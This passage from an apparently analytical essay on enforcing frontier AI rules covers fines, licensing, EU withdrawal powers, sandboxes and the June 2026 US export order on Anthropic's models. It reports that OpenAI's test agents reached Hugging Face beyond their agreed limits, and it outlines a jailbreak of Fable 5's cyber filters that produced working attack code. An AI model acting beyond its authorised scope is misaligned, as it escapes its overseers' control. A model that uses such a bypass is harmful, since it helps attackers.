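The most serious omission is harm that money can't repair. Suppose skipping the tests adds one chance in a thousand of a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, which is more than the maximum fine on the $20 billion company even if punishment were certain. A fine smaller than the expected harm could still prevent the breach if it exceeded the developer's gain. But a 3 percent fine won't exceed that gain if skipping the tests gives the developer a lasting lead over rivals worth several billion dollars. If the disaster happens, the company may be bankrupt and unable to pay the fine or compensate the victims. For risks like these,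 an order that stops the dangerous conduct beforehand is more useful than a larger fine afterwards.

### Persuasion first, punishment in reserve

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that regulators should usually begin with persuasion. They picture enforcement as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, where an official explains the problem and the company corrects it. If it doesn't, the official moves up to a warning, then to civil and criminal penalties, and finally to suspending or revoking the company's licence. When the company cooperates again, the official moves back down.

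Ayres and Braithwaite argue that companies have different motives, and that an official can't tell at the start which motives a given company has. Punishing a well-meaning company for an honest mistake may make it defensive and less willing to share information. Relying on persuasion alone lets a cynical company ignore the rules. Starting gently and escalating when necessary works reasonably well for both. It also saves money, because persuasion costs less than litigation. But the cynical company will respond to persuasion only if it believes that severe penalties will follow if it doesn't comply.

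The Commission's powers fit this structure fairly well. They range from informal dialogue at the base, through binding commitments, requested measures and fines, to removal from the market at the top. The Commission doesn't have to use them in order. It can fine a developer for breaching the act without first requesting a correction, and it can use interim measures in an emergency.

California's action against OpenAI resembles an escalation up the enforcement pyramid. If Bonta's account of the subpoenas is accurate, OpenAI cooperated poorly, which gave him good reason to move from investigating to suing.

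One weakness of the pyramid for frontier AI is that it relies on repeated dealings, in which the regulator adjusts its approach to how the company responds. That works for a factory that sometimes exceeds its pollution limit, but it works badly when the first serious failure could be a catastrophe or when the regulator can't see whether the developer has fixed the problem. A regulator who suspects that a model's weights are easy to steal shouldn't spend months on persuasion before requiring better security.

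### How soon to use the powers

Mätzler describes the AI Office's supervision before August 2026 as "very cooperative". The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want a firmer approach. In an open letter to EU leaders, they ask the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and market removal. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell also signed the letter.

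The Commission says it is patient in cases under the Digital Services Act because it wants decisions that will survive in court and cares more about improving services than about punishing companies, InSüdthüringen reports. For example, it closed one of its cases against Facebook and Instagram after Meta promised, among other things, to make it easier to report illegal content. The same reasons apply to AI. The Commission still doesn't know how many incidents there have been, and lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers models in testing. If the Commission lost its first case on that point, every developer would know that it couldn't penalise failures during testing.

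The Commission also has to consider the US government, which has objected strongly to European fines on American technology companies. In December 2025, after the Commission fined X, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act, from entering the country. US trade officials also threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. A fine on OpenAI could provoke similar retaliation. The Commission has a better answer to US objections this time, because California is suing OpenAI over the same intrusion. According to ECO, Virkkunen pointed out in November that several American states were investigating.

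The signatories are right that the Commission should escalate, but a fine would be a poor first step. It could instead evaluate the models involved in the incidents and ask OpenAI and Anthropic for binding commitments on how they isolate and monitor their tests. Neither step requires proof that a company was negligent in July. The companies might refuse to make commitments about unreleased models, since they could argue that the act doesn't cover such models. The Commission would then have to decide whether to test that argument in court. If it kept avoiding the question because of pressure from Washington, developers would have less reason to take the next dialogue seriously.

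## Keeping or removing a model from the market

Unlike a fine, which leaves a dangerous model on sale, market exclusion means refusing, suspending or withdrawing permission to offer a model in a jurisdiction or to a class of customers. It is at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. Wrongly excluding a model does serious harm, because honest customers lose access along with attackers.

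Authorities can keep a model off the market by requiring a licence before release, remove it after release, or block certain customers, such as foreigners or government departments, from using it. The burden of proof differs in each case.

| Form of exclusion | Who must prove what | Cost of excluding a safe model | Cost of allowing a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | The developer, that the model meets the standard | The public waits for something useful, and few people notice | Harm spreads under an official approval |
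| Suspension, withdrawal or recall | The authority, that there is a breach or a serious risk | Customers lose a tool they already rely on | Harm continues while officials gather evidence |
| Ban on a category | The authority, that a product belongs to the category | Legitimate products near the boundary disappear | Banned products survive under another description |
| Export control | The authority, that there is an unacceptable risk; then the developer, that it deserves a licence | Foreign customers turn to rivals | A hostile state gains the capability |
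| Procurement ban | The government buyer, that the supplier is a risk | The government loses a good supplier | The government depends on an unreliable one |

The burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Suppose that keeping a safe model off the market costs society $1 billion and letting a dangerous one on costs $100 billion. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, exclusion is cheaper on average when

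p × 100 > (1 − p) × 1

which is true whenever p is above about 1 percent. If the best estimate is 5 percent, a developer that had to prove its model safe would probably fail, and so would an authority that had to prove it dangerous. The model would stay off the market under a licensing law and on it under a withdrawal power, with the same evidence. In this example the licence gives the better result. If excluding a safe model cost $20 billion instead, the threshold would rise to about 17 percent and the licence would give the worse one.

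### The case for licensing

Anderljung and colleagues describe licensing as a way to prevent harm rather than punish developers afterwards. They point to aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking, where companies need permission before they do something dangerous. A frontier developer would need a licence to deploy a new model widely, and would keep the licence only while complying with safety standards.

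A licence could also be required for development, because one that applied only at release would come too late to prevent theft or risky internal use. A development licence might require good security and a risk assessment before a large training run. There are precedents in the United States, where an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate before anyone may fly it and laboratories must register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens.

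The best-known approval system is that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, covers thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Under US law in 1960, a new drug could go on sale after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, kept thalidomide off the US market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence. In 1962 Congress changed the default so that a company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and required the company to show that the drug was both safe and effective.

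Carpenter argues that the FDA's power to keep drugs off the market also gave it influence over research. Companies designed their trials to satisfy the agency because they couldn't sell their drugs otherwise. Disclosure rules can tempt a developer to avoid a test that might embarrass it, but under a licensing law, a developer that skipped a required test couldn't sell its model.

### The case against licensing

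Carpenter himself doubts that the drug system would transfer easily. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends on them. They find four areas of poor fit with frontier AI:

- it is hard to define the product that the regulator approves;
- nobody can put reliable probabilities on many of the harms;
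- risks can spread beyond the people who use the product;
- many companies share the work of building, adapting and deploying a model.

Defining the product is perhaps the most practical difficulty. A pill has the same chemical composition ten years after its trial, but a developer may change a model's safeguards every week, and customers add their own tools and data. If regulators required approval for every change, a developer might have to wait for permission to repair a faulty filter. If they required it only for new models, the product in use would soon differ from the one they had approved.

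Drug trials can show that a medicine is safe enough for most patients, but model tests rarely prove that a dangerous capability is absent, so a developer that truly had to prove its model safe might never be able to. Officials also have reason to be cautious. People can identify the victims of a bad approval, but those who would have benefited from a delayed product often don't know it, so an agency that cares about its reputation will tend to fear approving a harmful product more than delaying a useful one.

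Critics also worry about competition. David Sacks, the White House adviser, opposed licensing as a route to "regulatory capture" by the largest laboratories, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A start-up may run out of money paying lawyers and waiting months for approval, which large companies can afford to do. Anderljung and colleagues accept much of this. They would reserve licensing for the riskiest activities, after evidence that weaker rules were inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models of the time could be excessive.

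A narrow licence would avoid some of these problems. The law could require evidence that the developer has secured the weights, completed specified tests and let outsiders attack the safeguards, rather than proof that the model is safe. An official can check all of that within weeks. The licence would still let some dangerous models through, but it would stop a company from releasing a model that nobody outside the company had examined.

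### Restriction, withdrawal and recall in Europe

The EU does not require developers to get a licence before releasing a general-purpose model. After release, the Commission can use Article 93 of the AI Act to request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The AI Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, so the definitions apply only by analogy. Withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching more customers. Recall also covers products that customers already have, which are returned to the supplier or disabled. For a chatbot, a withdrawal might end new subscriptions, and a recall would also switch off existing ones. A restriction could be milder, such as allowing sales only to vetted hospitals and security firms.

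The clause on withdrawal is subject only to the article's general requirement that a measure be "necessary and appropriate", while the clause on reducing systemic risks also requires an evaluation that raises serious concern. On a plain reading, then, the Commission surprisingly needs less evidence to remove a model than to order better safeguards. A court would probably correct this by asking why a milder measure wouldn't have been enough, since EU law requires authorities to act proportionately.

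The December 2026 ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery applies even if the seller has done a safety assessment, because the legislature has already decided that these products don't belong on the market. An authority has to prove what the product does, but not how much harm it has caused.

Such a ban makes sense when the product has almost no legitimate use. Europe loses very little by banning an app that undresses strangers in photographs. A general image generator is a harder case, because users may find ways to make such pictures even if its developer forbids them. Banning a frontier model's capabilities would be harder still, because the skill that lets a model break into a network also lets a security team find the vulnerability before an attacker does. This was a large part of the dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026.

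### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had filters that blocked most cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work.

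Within two days, researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's filters. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Drawing on several media reports, Nolan (2026) recounts in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on Thursday. On Friday the government asked Anthropic to pull Fable, and a source familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to do so.

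At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He said there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion, Freifeld of Reuters reported from a copy of the letter.

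Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell one company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. Commerce has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to foreigners everywhere, including in the United States.

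American export law makes that possible through *deemed exports*. If a company shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its California office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. Lutnick's order therefore covered a Canadian working for Anthropic in San Francisco as well as a customer in Toronto. It exempted American citizens and lawful permanent residents.

The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreign users inside the United States, such as a student in Boston, so the company switched off both models for everyone. A few weeks' notice might have let it build an identity check and keep its American customers, but an official who feared an imminent attack would have been reluctant to wait that long.

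### What the two sides said

Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the flaw as enabling a "cyber weapon". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, officials say that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened up the full cyber abilities of the stronger model.

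People close to Anthropic dispute nearly all of this. They told Fox Business that the first call contained no technical details, only the demand to remove Fable, and that the company never refused to fix anything. One told Freifeld that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved its deployment. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the jailbreak as asking the model to read particular code and repair its flaws. It says this revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find.

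In the Amazon report, Fable produced working attack code for one vulnerability. Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tested could do the same, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

This is better evidence than the government has published, since other researchers could repeat the comparison. But even if weak models can reproduce a demonstration, which means it wasn't dangerous, a stronger model might do much more with the same technique on a harder target. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, though it had obvious commercial reasons to reach that conclusion. The government may also have had secret evidence. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but didn't establish any basis for it. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this with the company.

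Both accounts agree that Amazon found a bypass, that officials asked for Fable's withdrawal, and that the model stayed online while Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow. Even if the government's account is right, the order seems too broad. Amazon's bypass concerned Fable's filters, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from security teams that were meant to have it without those filters.

### Easing and withdrawal

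Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. He attached to his second letter a list of organisations that could receive Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable, which remained unavailable, but restoring it first is reasonable when the customers are known.

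On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to the public the next day. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists what Anthropic had agreed to:

- detect and report security risks proactively;
- work with the government on release protocols for current and future models;
- disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

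Lutnick reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help evaluators and a share of its computing power.

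Executive Order 14409, signed ten days before the June letter, disclaims mandatory licensing, but the administration obtained something close to it. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said that any model at or above the level of Mythos would need to go through the administration. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, was asked whether the government could make the next laboratory come forward (S&P Global, 2026). He answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed outside the voluntary scheme.

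### Is using a model an export?

The order's legal basis is uncertain. Fable customers send questions and receive answers over the internet, while the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power.

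The government's best reply may be that a model's answers can count as technology. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this could arguably include instructions for a cyberattack. The government could also argue that rivals can train their own models on the answers (distillation). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds neither argument convincing for this order, because Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers, and export rules don't treat the mere possibility of extracting technology as its release. For example, compiled software is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though engineers can sometimes reverse-engineer it.

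The provision on military intelligence also fits poorly, because it concerns a short list of countries. A risk of Russian spying does little to explain why users elsewhere, such as a hospital in Manchester, should lose access to the model.

### Four tests for a removal order

An authority that takes a product away from millions of people should apply a published standard, have someone independent check the facts, give its reasons and allow an appeal. Courts and foreign governments are also more likely to respect an order that meets these criteria.

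No published standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be before the government could act. Four members of Congress from both parties asked for such a standard and for the criteria for lifting the order in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would rate jailbreaks by how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how little effort they take to use and how easily others could find them. Such a scale would have given both sides specific criteria to argue over in June, though a public body should decide which score justifies removal.

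The record on independence is mixed. Amazon sells its own AI models and also invests in Anthropic, so it had competing interests. Kessler testified that the order was based on the government's own evaluation, not on a phone call, and named the Commerce Department's testing centre as the place where such assessments happen. The government has not published an assessment. Unlike an ordinary licence application, the letter did not need approval from other departments. Anthropic says the testing centre later examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an order based on their weakness. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, but they were offering an opinion and had not run a joint test.

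In his letter to Anthropic, Lutnick named the risk of diversion and the laws he relied on, but didn't say what the models could do for a foreign military or how he had reached his conclusion. The public learned this only because journalists obtained the letter. When he lifted the controls, he cited Anthropic's commitments and a new evaluation of the risk, but didn't publish the evaluation either.

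Appeal was the weakest point. The export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual rules on judicial review, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, made such a challenge in court on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, so the judge probably had little left to block. In practice, Anthropic appealed by sending engineers to Washington to negotiate while its product stayed offline.

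An order under Article 93 would give a developer more explanation and a better route of appeal than Washington's order did, because the Commission must state its grounds and the developer can go to the EU courts. Its standard, "necessary and appropriate", is hardly more precise. It would also be slower. Developers usually have ten working days to respond, so an authority that gave notice on 12 June could not normally have acted before 26 June, when Washington was already easing its order. The EU allows faster action in an emergency, and the Fable dispute would have tested how readily officials declare one.

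*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes an American agency with graded remedies. A narrow jailbreak would lead to a repair and monitoring, and a serious one to controlled access. For an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the specific claim before imposing a temporary order. That is too short to evaluate a frontier model from scratch, but it should be enough to run Amazon's prompts on Fable and a few competitors. The order would lapse unless the agency produced written findings within 30 days, and the government would bear the burden of proof throughout. Rasser also wants a 30-day review before every release, which is a form of licensing, although a developer would not have to prove its model safe.

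### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It had refused contract terms that would have allowed the military to use its models for all lawful purposes, because it was concerned about mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the government designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which let the Pentagon bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work. Some people suspected that the June export order was retaliation, partly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed it as proof that he had been right, but Sacks denied a connection.

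Courts have disagreed over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California struck down one as invalid under its statute and unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic might act with "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the statute concerns what a supplier does, not its motives. It was enough that Anthropic could alter its model to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the petition has a better chance than usual because of the dissent and the conflicting California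 judgment.

The designation does not remove Claude from the commercial market or from all of the federal government, but it may still be bad for safety. A procurement ban can encourage developers to add safeguards if the buyer demands them. Here the buyer objected to a developer's restrictions, so other companies that want defence contracts have reason to impose fewer restrictions.

### Copies, customers and departures

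An authority can withdraw Fable because it runs on servers that Anthropic controls. Once a model's weights are public, as LLaMA's were in 2023, nobody can withdraw it. A recall order could make the developer and large hosting companies delete their copies, which would slow casual users, but a criminal group would keep its own. An authority can therefore fully exclude an open model only by refusing permission before release. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable on Amazon's demonstration, comes from a Chinese family of models with published weights, and the June order couldn't affect it.

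Removal also harms people who had nothing to do with the breach. The British politician Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK were using Fable when it disappeared. Legion told the court that losing access was making its business less viable, according to Rasser. Security teams lost a defensive tool when officials feared more attacks. Customers could move to Anthropic's older models, which stayed online, but software built around one model may need testing before it works properly with another. Authorities could reduce the damage by letting critical users keep supervised access for a few weeks, as long as the danger doesn't come from those users or from the model acting by itself.

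French politicians concluded that a country that depends on foreign AI can lose access to it overnight. If enough customers agree, they will buy from Chinese developers or build their own models, and a future American order will remove less of the world's AI capability.

Developers can also leave by choice. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty. A country's leverage depends on how much a developer earns there. Suppose a developer earns $400 million of its $20 billion worldwide turnover in one country. It would probably stay if complying cost $50 million. If the country demanded a safeguard that reduced worldwide sales by $1 billion, the developer would do better to leave or to sell a separate version there. Small countries can still have some influence. In 2023 OpenAI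 blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority, then changed its privacy practices and restored the service about four weeks later.

### Closing markets to whole jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes that countries combine their leverage by creating an International AI Organization. The organization would set minimum standards of oversight and check whether each country's regulators enforced them. It would certify jurisdictions rather than companies or models, so governments would have to prove that they met the standards.

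Members would then enforce the standards through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could refuse to export specialised chips to those jurisdictions. Certification could require a country to adopt both restrictions, so that it couldn't enjoy the benefits while trading freely with uncertified jurisdictions. A developer that moved somewhere with weak rules would lose access to customers in member countries and perhaps to specialised chips.

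Parts of this already work in other fields. American aviation officials assess whether foreign regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails can't open new routes to the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks are more cautious about doing business with those countries, and governments often change their laws to get off the list.

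If an international body certified countries, it wouldn't have to inspect every laboratory, and developers might reveal secrets to their own government that they would never show a foreign inspector. But an aeroplane is much easier to stop at a border than the influence of an AI model. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car's brakes. Mistakes would also do great harm, since a careful company would lose its foreign customers if its government failed an inspection.

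The scheme depends most on large markets joining. Trager and colleagues expect it to become practical as governments agree on the risks and on minimum standards, but there has been little agreement so far. If the standard required a regulator with legal power to stop an unsafe release, the United States might not qualify, because its federal testing is voluntary and its use of export controls is legally doubtful. Other governments would then have to decide whether to close their markets to most of the world's leading models.

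## Guidance, support and supervised experimentation

A developer that wants to obey the law may not know what it requires. Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, for example, and a company could spend a year on defences that the AI Office then finds inadequate. Enabling work is meant to prevent this, and it benefits both the company and the regulator.

### Why regulators help

Unclear rules waste effort. If a hundred companies each pay a lawyer €20,000 to answer the same question, they spend €2 million on an answer the regulator could have given once, in a page of guidance. Some will still get it wrong, and the regulator will have to spend time correcting them.

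Regulators also learn from early contact with companies. Brookings' *The AI regulatory toolbox* (2023) argues that officials who see a system during development find out how companies build such systems and can point out legal problems while they are still cheap to fix.

Small firms need the most help, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a firm's size. A compliance programme costing €200,000 a year takes 10 percent of a €2 million turnover but 0.001 percent of a €20 billion one. Frontier developers can afford the lawyers they need, so this reason for support applies mainly to the companies that build products on their models.

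### Four kinds of help

*Guidelines and templates* explain how an authority understands the law. Guidelines don't bind the courts, but EU courts generally hold the Commission to its own guidelines unless it has good reasons to depart from them. In its 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the Commission indicated that a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 10^25. Hardly any start-up could afford this, so nearly all of them can tell from the guidelines that modifying such a model won't make them a provider.

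Draft guidance is much less useful than final guidance. In July 2026 the European Commission finished consulting on draft guidelines about which AI systems count as high-risk. Under the draft, a company can't avoid the category just by having a human take part in the decision, or by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms while promoting them in its marketing. The final version had still not been published on 20 November, according to The Legal 500.

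Templates can have more legal force. Some organisations that use high-risk systems will have to assess how those systems affect fundamental rights before using them. Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027, and that these organisations will have to use the final version. The Digital Omnibus (the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026)), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also provides for a simplified documentation form for smaller companies. The bodies that certify high-risk systems must accept this form.

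*Informal dialogue* is faster and can deal with a company's particular problem, but it gives a developer little legal protection. EU courts protect a company that relied on an official's assurance only if the assurance was precise, unconditional and within the official's authority. A remark that a security plan "looks sensible" would not qualify. A record of the conversation might still help the developer show that it wasn't negligent.

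*Regulatory sandboxes and real-world testing* let a company try out a product under agreed conditions. Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act cover sandboxes, and Article 59 allows companies to reuse personal data in them for certain public-interest projects, such as detecting disease. Articles 60 and 61 let a company test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox, normally for up to six months, extendable once. The company needs an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent. The Omnibus extended this option to AI in products such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states set up similar tests for AI in vehicles and aircraft.

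*Public resources* include test suites, computing power and access for researchers. The EU funds Testing and Experimentation Facilities, which support sandboxes, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe*. They specialise in health, farming, manufacturing and cities, so they would be of little use to a developer concerned about biological weapons. The UK AI Security Institute's free testing software, Inspect, is more relevant to frontier models. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

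Outside researchers need legal protection as well as equipment. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith. Platforms suspended some accounts during the US Government Accountability Office's covert tests, and a graduate student would have more trouble than a federal agency getting around such suspensions.

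| Tool | What it gives a developer in law | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | A reading of the law that the Commission generally has to follow | Courts can disagree |
| Templates | Sometimes a form that authorities or certifiers must accept | The content can still be inadequate |
| Informal dialogue | Little, unless an official gives a precise assurance | Other authorities needn't agree |
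| Regulatory sandbox | Protection from fines, and a report to use as evidence | Liability for damage remains |
| Real-world testing outside a sandbox | Permission to test before sale | No promise of protection from fines |
| Public resources | No protection, but better evidence | The developer remains responsible |

### From application to exit report

Suppose a start-up has written software that ranks job applicants. Before selling it, the company wants to know whether its checks for bias would satisfy the regulator.

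A start-up applies to the national authority to join an AI regulatory sandbox, and the authority must use fair and transparent selection criteria and decide within three months, according to Blue Note Logic's *Detailed arrangements for, and functioning of, AI regulatory sandboxes*. Under draft rules that the European Commission published in December 2025, small firms would take part for free and authorities could recover their costs from larger ones (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*).

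The company and the authority then agree on a *sandbox plan*, which sets the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The plan might let three employers use the software for four months, have a recruiter check every ranking, and require the trial to stop if the software rejects qualified women noticeably more often than qualified men.

During the trial, officials advise the start-up on risks and whether its safeguards work. If they find a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, they can suspend or end the trial, as WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) explains. The data protection authority also takes part because the software processes personal data.

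Afterwards the authority writes an *exit report* on the activities, results and lessons. On request, the start-up also gets written proof of what it completed successfully. Article 57, reproduced on the page *Measures in Support of Innovation* of the online guide *EU AI Act*, lets the start-up use both documents in its conformity assessment, but not in place of it. A high-risk system must pass this assessment before sale.

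Authorities may not fine a participant for breaching the AI Act if the participant keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, according to the clause reproduced by activeMind.legal. Protection from fines under other laws applies only if the authority responsible for that law helped to supervise the trial and gave guidance. The start-up remains liable for damage, so a job applicant who lost an interview because of a faulty ranking could still sue.

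### How many sandboxes are running

Spain opened the first sandbox under the AI Act in 2025. In *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reports that the sandbox received 44 applications and that 11 systems finished. Participants were trained on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and then had them checked against the AI Act. The organisers turned what they learned into technical guides that any company can read.

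Few other countries have got that far. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites a count from August 2025 by the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern. Spain's sandbox was running, five member states were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. In May 2026 the 27 member states still had only one operational sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

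Spain's programme closed on 12 June 2026, so no national AI Act sandbox is now running unless another country has opened one since. Spain plans new calls for applicants, and Germany's network regulator has a pilot project that simulates a sandbox, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*. *Unlocking Innovation*, an overview of national preparations, also counts a Danish sandbox as operational, but that sandbox concentrates on data protection and has yet to add compliance with the AI Act. The Omnibus gives every member state until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running, a year longer than before.

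The United States has a few state schemes. For example, Delaware has approved a sandbox, according to IAPP's *Global AI Sandboxes* (2025).

### Why frontier models fit badly

Article 57 covers AI *systems*, such as a chatbot or a recruitment tool, but doesn't mention the general-purpose models inside them. The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up its own sandbox for the systems it supervises, so a frontier developer like OpenAI could apply with a new version of ChatGPT. Small and medium-sized firms would have priority, as would "small mid-caps", which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million.

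It is unclear how far the protection from fines would reach in such a trial. The clause covers breaches of "this Regulation", so a developer could argue that it also covers breaches of the Article 55 duties for the underlying model. A court should probably reject this argument, because a plan for testing a chatbot doesn't address how the company guards its model's weights. But the AI Office should still state in the plan that the protection doesn't extend to those duties.

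The larger difficulty is practical. The recruitment software has one job, so a trial with three employers can reveal much of what may go wrong. A frontier model can write poetry, repair software and help plan an attack, and good results on the first two tasks provide almost no evidence about the third.

Small trials also miss rare failures. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A trial with 1,000 people who each have ten conversations a week for 12 weeks produces 120,000 conversations. The probability of seeing the failure at least once is

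1 − (1 − 0.000001)^120,000 ≈ 11 percent

After release, a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 such failures daily. A malicious user would look for the failure deliberately and is unlikely to volunteer for a supervised trial.

A trial can also spread beyond its agreed limits. Faulty recruitment software stays with the three employers, but the agents OpenAI was testing in July 2026 reached Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. A sandbox plan cannot protect an organisation that nobody expected the model to contact.

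### Staged release

A developer could instead expand access to a model in steps and check what happens at each one. Irene Solaiman, Miles Brundage and colleagues described an early example in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November 2019, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse between releases. Because it published the weights, it could not have withdrawn any version after releasing it.

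In *Structured Access*, Toby Shevlane (2022) proposed that developers keep a model's weights and let people use the model through a controlled service. Developers can then give different users access to different capabilities and withdraw access if something goes wrong. Combined with expanding access gradually, this is the closest equivalent to a sandbox for a frontier model.

Companies already do part of this through limited releases, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI with GPT-5.6. But neither company published a plan defining what would count as failure, or an exit report afterwards. Without a plan, a limited release can differ from a normal launch only in having fewer customers.

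A supervised version for a model with strong hacking skills might have three stages:

- The developer and government testers use the model on a simulated network with no outside connections.
- Fifty vetted security firms use it for two months on systems they own, while the developer logs every session and reports incidents within a day.
- The public gets a version with stronger filters, after the oversight body has read a report on the earlier stages.

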